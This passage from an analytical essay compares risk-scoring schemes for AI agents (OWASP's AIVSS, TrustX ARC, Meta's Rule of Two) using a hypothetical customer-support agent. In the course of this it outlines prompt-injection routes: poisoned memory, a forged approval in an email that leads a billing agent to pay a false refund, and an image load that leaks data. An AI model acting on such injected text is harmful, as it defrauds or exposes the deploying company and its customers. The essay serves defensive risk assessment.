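The uplift is a fraction of the gap between the CVSS base score and 10, so a feature adds less when the base score is high. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, raising a factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.097 × (10 − CVSS).

| CVSS base | Added by one full factor |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.77 |
| 6.0 | 0.39 |
| 8.0 | 0.19 |
| 9.4 | 0.06 |

Some compression is unavoidable on a scale that ends at 10, and a flaw with a base score of 9.4 needs fixing whatever the agent can do. But internet exposure raises the base score, which leaves less room for the agent's features to add points. Giving the support agent a memory adds 0.39 points when only employees can write to it, and 0.19 when anyone on the internet can. The memory is more dangerous in the second case, because strangers can poison it only if outside text reaches it.

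The formula has the opposite effect at the bottom of the scale. With a factor sum of 6.0, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 ends up at 5.9, which is Medium, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 2.8 or more reaches High. As a result, ratings cluster near the top of the scale in OWASP's ten worked examples. By CVSS alone, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. With the uplift, seven are Critical and three High.

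OWASP treats a large uplift as a sign that the main problem is how the agent is deployed. In its example of an attacker who gradually changes an assistant's goal, the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. The remedy in such cases is to reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than concentrate on the technical flaw. This advice is useful because nobody can patch prompt injection completely.

OWASP also says that the uplift can substantially change the order in which a company should fix its flaws. In theory it can, but the order in the ten examples is almost the same as it would be with CVSS scores alone. Only cascading failures and impersonation change places. Cascading failures rise from 7.1 to 9.4, and impersonation rises from 7.4 to 9.3.

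### A mitigation factor that undercuts the floor

OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but strong defences can take the final score below it. This is because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total. The extended support agent would fall from 8.3 to 5.6, below its CVSS score of 6.0. With the public inbox, it would fall from 9.2 to 6.1, below a CVSS score of 8.0.

The multiplication also caps the score. A flaw with strong defences can score at most 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is too low for a High rating, and one with partial defences can score at most 8.3, which is too low for Critical. An assessor's opinion of the defences can therefore keep a flaw out of the higher ratings, whatever else is recorded about the agent.

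Defences can reasonably reduce the base, because the underlying flaw is less harmful if, for example, ordinary software refuses every refund to a new account. To keep the base as a floor, OWASP could apply the mitigation factor to the uplift alone, which would give the extended agent 7.6 instead of 5.6.

OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. The value reflects the designers' consensus that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictability. For now, OWASP assumes that defences are weak unless the assessor can show that they have been validated and hold under real operating conditions. Few injection filters would qualify as strong, given how easily adaptive attackers beat the ones that Nasr and colleagues tested.

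The same control can also lower the score twice. Suppose the company holds every refund until an employee arrives in the morning. The autonomy factor drops from 1 to 0.5, because the agent now acts alone only on less critical tasks, and the score falls to 8.1. If the assessor also counts the hold as a partial mitigation, the score falls to 6.8, which is Medium. Other controls don't lower any of the factors. For example, keeping separate notes for each customer leaves persistence at 1, because the agent still has long-term memory.

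### Do the features add or multiply?

The earlier formula for expected loss, N × p × L, suggests that the effects of features add when they raise the same term and multiply when they raise different terms.

Suppose the support agent receives 10 hostile texts a year and follows 1% of them, and each successful attack costs £10. The expected loss is £1 a year. A public inbox raises the number of texts to 1,000, and a billing agent raises the cost of a successful attack to £90.

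| Set-up | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 × 0.01 × £10 | £1 |
| Public inbox only | 1,000 × 0.01 × £10 | £100 |
| Billing agent only | 10 × 0.01 × £90 | £9 |
| Both | 1,000 × 0.01 × £90 | £900 |

Separately, the two features add £99 and £8. If their effects added up, the total with both would be £108, but it is £900, because every extra email could now trigger a refund. In contrast, another 200 hostile texts from the courier's delivery notes would only add to the 1,000 emails, making 1,200. All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the model is equally easy to steer in every set-up.

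Some features add less risk in combination than they seem to. For example, removing the employee who approves each action adds little risk if that employee rarely rejects dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the company's employee does no better, removing them multiplies losses by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.136), or about 1.16. Removing a reviewer who catches 90% of false refunds would multiply losses by ten.

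The same feature adds fewer points to an AIVSS score as the base rises, because the gap below 10 shrinks. AIVSS therefore wouldn't work as a logarithmic scale, like earthquake magnitude, if adding points were meant to correspond to multiplying losses. OWASP doesn't claim that it does. OWASP advises assessors to consider how combinations of agents, tools and policies may create risks that none of them has alone, but the formula has no term for such combinations, so assessors have to rely entirely on their own judgement.

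There is little direct evidence on how these features combine, because experiments tend to examine one at a time. Dash and colleagues compared memory systems, for example, and Triedman and colleagues compared ways of arranging agents. Aviv and colleagues rated a reused payment mandate at 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several, but the difference came from the scoring rules, not from measured harm. A proper test would require building the same agent with every combination of the five features, or 2^5 = 32 versions, and attacking each in the same way. At 200 attacks per version, that would take 6,400 runs, far fewer than the 272,000 attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

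### Tiers set by the worst feature

A framework can also base its rating on an agent's riskiest feature. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, persistence, reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of ways data can leave. An agent is in Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or runs with a person only observing. Tier 3 agents need strict controls such as continuous monitoring and third-party validation.

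Under the rule, one dangerous property can raise a system's rating even if many others are harmless. In ARC's example, a tool that supports clinical or financial decisions averages only 1.42 across the twelve dimensions but goes into Tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

The support agent shows the drawback of this approach. If the company classes its customer records as regulated data, the agent starts in Tier 3 and none of the five extensions can change its rating. If it classes them as confidential, the agent starts in Tier 2, and long-term memory alone moves it to Tier 3. Adding delegation, MCP and unattended running after that doesn't change the rating. The company can use the scheme to decide when to start being strict, but not to judge whether the next extension is worse than the last.

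Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the rule is too restrictive, and acknowledge that some valuable tools have high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. That is a good argument for examining every Tier 3 agent closely, but it doesn't help a company with thirty such agents decide which to examine first.

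The framework also calculates an average score, which is supposed to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2 but never affects the result. Tier 1 already requires a score of 1 on every dimension, which rules out any agent with an average of 1.5 or more. The tier therefore depends only on the agent's worst score and its separate autonomy level.

The framework's designers admit that the scoring is subjective, even with a detailed rubric. Their example payment agent can execute purchases and payments, yet it gets a 1 for authority to act, which the rubric defines as read-only or advisory. Full authority to execute transactions scores a 3 under the rubric, which would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The company's billing agent could land in either tier, depending on whether the assessor followed the rubric or the example.

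ARC gives a system with several agents the highest tier among them, so the support agent can't keep a mild rating if the billing agent behind it has a severe one. But a system of two Tier 2 agents is always in Tier 2, even if one reads strangers' email and the other acts on its summaries. External exposure isn't among the twelve dimensions, and the designers leave it for a later version. Opening the company's inbox to strangers would therefore not change the system's scores on these dimensions or on the ten AIVSS factors.

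Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) has a framework with the same initials, the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework. It traces risks to an agent's components, design and capabilities, and links each source to specific risks and technical controls. A company could treat the memory as a component, the handover to the billing agent as a design choice and paying refunds as a capability, and get a list of controls for each. These lists are more useful to an engineer than a single tier because they show what to build. A manager who wants to compare the support agent with twenty others would still need a way to rank them.

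### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Simon Willison described the "lethal trifecta" as the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. An injection can steal data only if an agent has all three. Willison doesn't trust filters to make this combination safe, because an attacker needs to get only one text past them.

The trifecta applies only when all three properties are present, a condition that neither AIVSS nor TrustX ARC can express. It also covers fewer risks than they do, because it leaves out attacks that don't need private data, such as a stranger tricking the billing agent into paying a false refund or getting an agent to delete files.

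Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, covers such cases by widening the third property. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates externally

If the task needs all three and the agent can't start afresh with an empty context window, the agent shouldn't run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to established principles such as least privilege.

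Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. He pointed out that an agent with only A and C can still do damage, because a stranger can direct the changes it makes. One of the rule's developers answered that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in a sandbox. This answer works, but it makes the result depend heavily on what the company considers sensitive. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

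The support agent had B from the beginning. The public inbox gives it A, and unattended replies give it C, so under the rule it shouldn't run overnight without a reliable check. The earlier version also has all three properties, even though an employee sends every reply, because a draft that loads an image from an outside address can leak data before anyone approves it, as in the attack modelled on EchoLeak. An assessor who doesn't know about that route will count only two.

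Memory and delegation create further ways to satisfy the rule without removing the risk. A fresh session is supposed to clear out hostile text, but an agent with persistent memory can carry that text into the new session. Delegation can divide the three properties between two agents. The support agent might read email and customer records without sending anything, while the billing agent makes payments without opening email. Each has only two properties, but a false claim of approval in an email can still reach the billing agent and lead to a payment. The company has to apply the rule to the whole chain of agents and to everything that an agent's memory can carry forward.

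The fallback is also weak if it relies on tired employees clicking through prompts. A check by ordinary software, such as confirming that the refund goes to the original card, is a better candidate for the "reliable" validation that Meta asks for.

The schemes count the five features in quite different places:

| Feature | AIVSS | TrustX ARC | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | CVSS base only | No dimension | Property A |
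| Persistent memory | Persistence | Persistence | Not counted, but undermines a fresh session |
| Delegation | Multi-agent factor and CVSS base | Control over other agents, and the highest tier in the system | Not counted unless applied to the whole chain |
| MCP connections | Tools | System reach and data egress paths | A, B or C, depending on the tool |
| Unattended operation | Autonomy | Autonomy | Not allowed with all three unless another reliable check replaces the person |

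For a quick decision about a new agent, the Rule of Two is probably the most useful of these, because it covers untrusted input directly and anyone can apply it in a few minutes. Its weakness is that it records each property only as yes or no. An agent that reads one supplier's invoices and an agent that reads the whole web both have property A, and issuing a £5 voucher counts the same as making a bank transfer.

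### Choosing tasks and widening access

The joint guidance of 1 May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the other Five Eyes countries starts with the task instead of a score. It advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a company can use it to rule out an agent for a job altogether, which it can't do with a severity rating.

By that standard, the support agent could sort incoming email by topic or suggest articles from a public help page. Looking up customer records would go too far, and so would issuing refunds unattended, however well the company limits them. Many companies will find this too cautious, since much of a support agent's value comes from handling individual customers' problems. But a company that departs from the advice should at least be able to explain why the benefit justifies doing so.

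The best illustration of widening access is the agencies' hypothetical case of an organisation that connected a scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. A review beforehand could have found the problem while it was still easy to fix.

OWASP calls for a new assessment on a regular schedule and whenever a company adds agents, tools, models, memory stores or outside connections. TrustX ARC calls for one when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment change. The company should therefore have rated the support agent again at each of its five extensions. If it had rated the agent only once, as a drafting assistant that an employee supervised, and then approved every extension as a minor update, the score on file would not account for any of the extensions.

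The company can also widen access in stages. It might let the agent send replies on one topic for a month before adding others, or start with a refund limit of £10 instead of £100. Small steps limit the loss from a mistake and produce records of how the agent behaves. They are less useful for revealing rare attacks, because a month without an incident may only mean that nobody has tried one.

### Do ratings predict harm?

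Consistent ratings can still be wrong. The best evidence on consistency comes from Aviv and colleagues, who asked eight people from universities and industry to use AIVSS to score 15 each of 25 threats to Google's payment protocol. The severity bands the researchers calculated from their answers matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%.

This agreement is encouraging for a scheme that relies so much on judgement, but people will often agree by chance when most threats fall into one or two bands. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98), where 1 is perfect agreement. The true level of agreement could therefore be excellent or only moderate. The raters also received ready-made descriptions of the threats and the system, whereas a company has to work out for itself what its agent can reach.

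The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum instead of filling the gap between the CVSS score and 10. Putting the support agent's numbers into both formulas shows how much this matters:

| Support agent | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (base 6.0, sum 3.0) | 4.4, Medium | 7.2, High |
| Extended (base 6.0, sum 6.0) | 5.8, Medium | 8.3, High |
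| Extended, with public inbox (base 8.0, sum 6.0) | 6.8, Medium | 9.2, Critical |

The agent is the same in both columns. The newer formula is more logical, because the old one lowered the result when the factor sum was below the CVSS score. But nobody can tell from the formulas alone whether Medium or Critical better describes what will happen to this company.

OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and treats their ranking of the ten main risks as an outside check on the framework, although the contributors helped to build it. Their ranking also fits poorly with the worked scores. They placed manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, but OWASP's example of it has the lowest score of the ten, at 7.1. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but the example of that risk scores 9.4. The ranking and the scores could both be right, because each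 example covers only one scenario, but the survey can't confirm the scores.

To test whether ratings predict incidents, companies would have to rate their agents before deployment, record every incident over the following year, and compare the incident rates in each band. One company couldn't do this alone, because the test needs many agents. Suppose 10% of agents rated High have an incident in a year, against 5% of those rated Medium. With 100 agents in each group, about ten High agents and five Medium agents would have incidents, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, the numbers would be about 100 and 50, which would be hard to explain by chance.

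Companies also respond to ratings, which complicates the comparison. If they protect their Critical agents well and neglect the Medium ones, the Medium ones may have more incidents, and the rating will look useless because companies acted on it. A fair study would have to record each agent's controls as well as its score.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which worked with OWASP on version 0.8, might be well placed to help if it can gather claims from many customers. Until somebody publishes claims data, a company can use these schemes to compare its own agents and see which feature raises a score. But it has no good reason to believe that an agent rated 8.3 will cause more harm than one rated 7.2, or to read either number as a probability.
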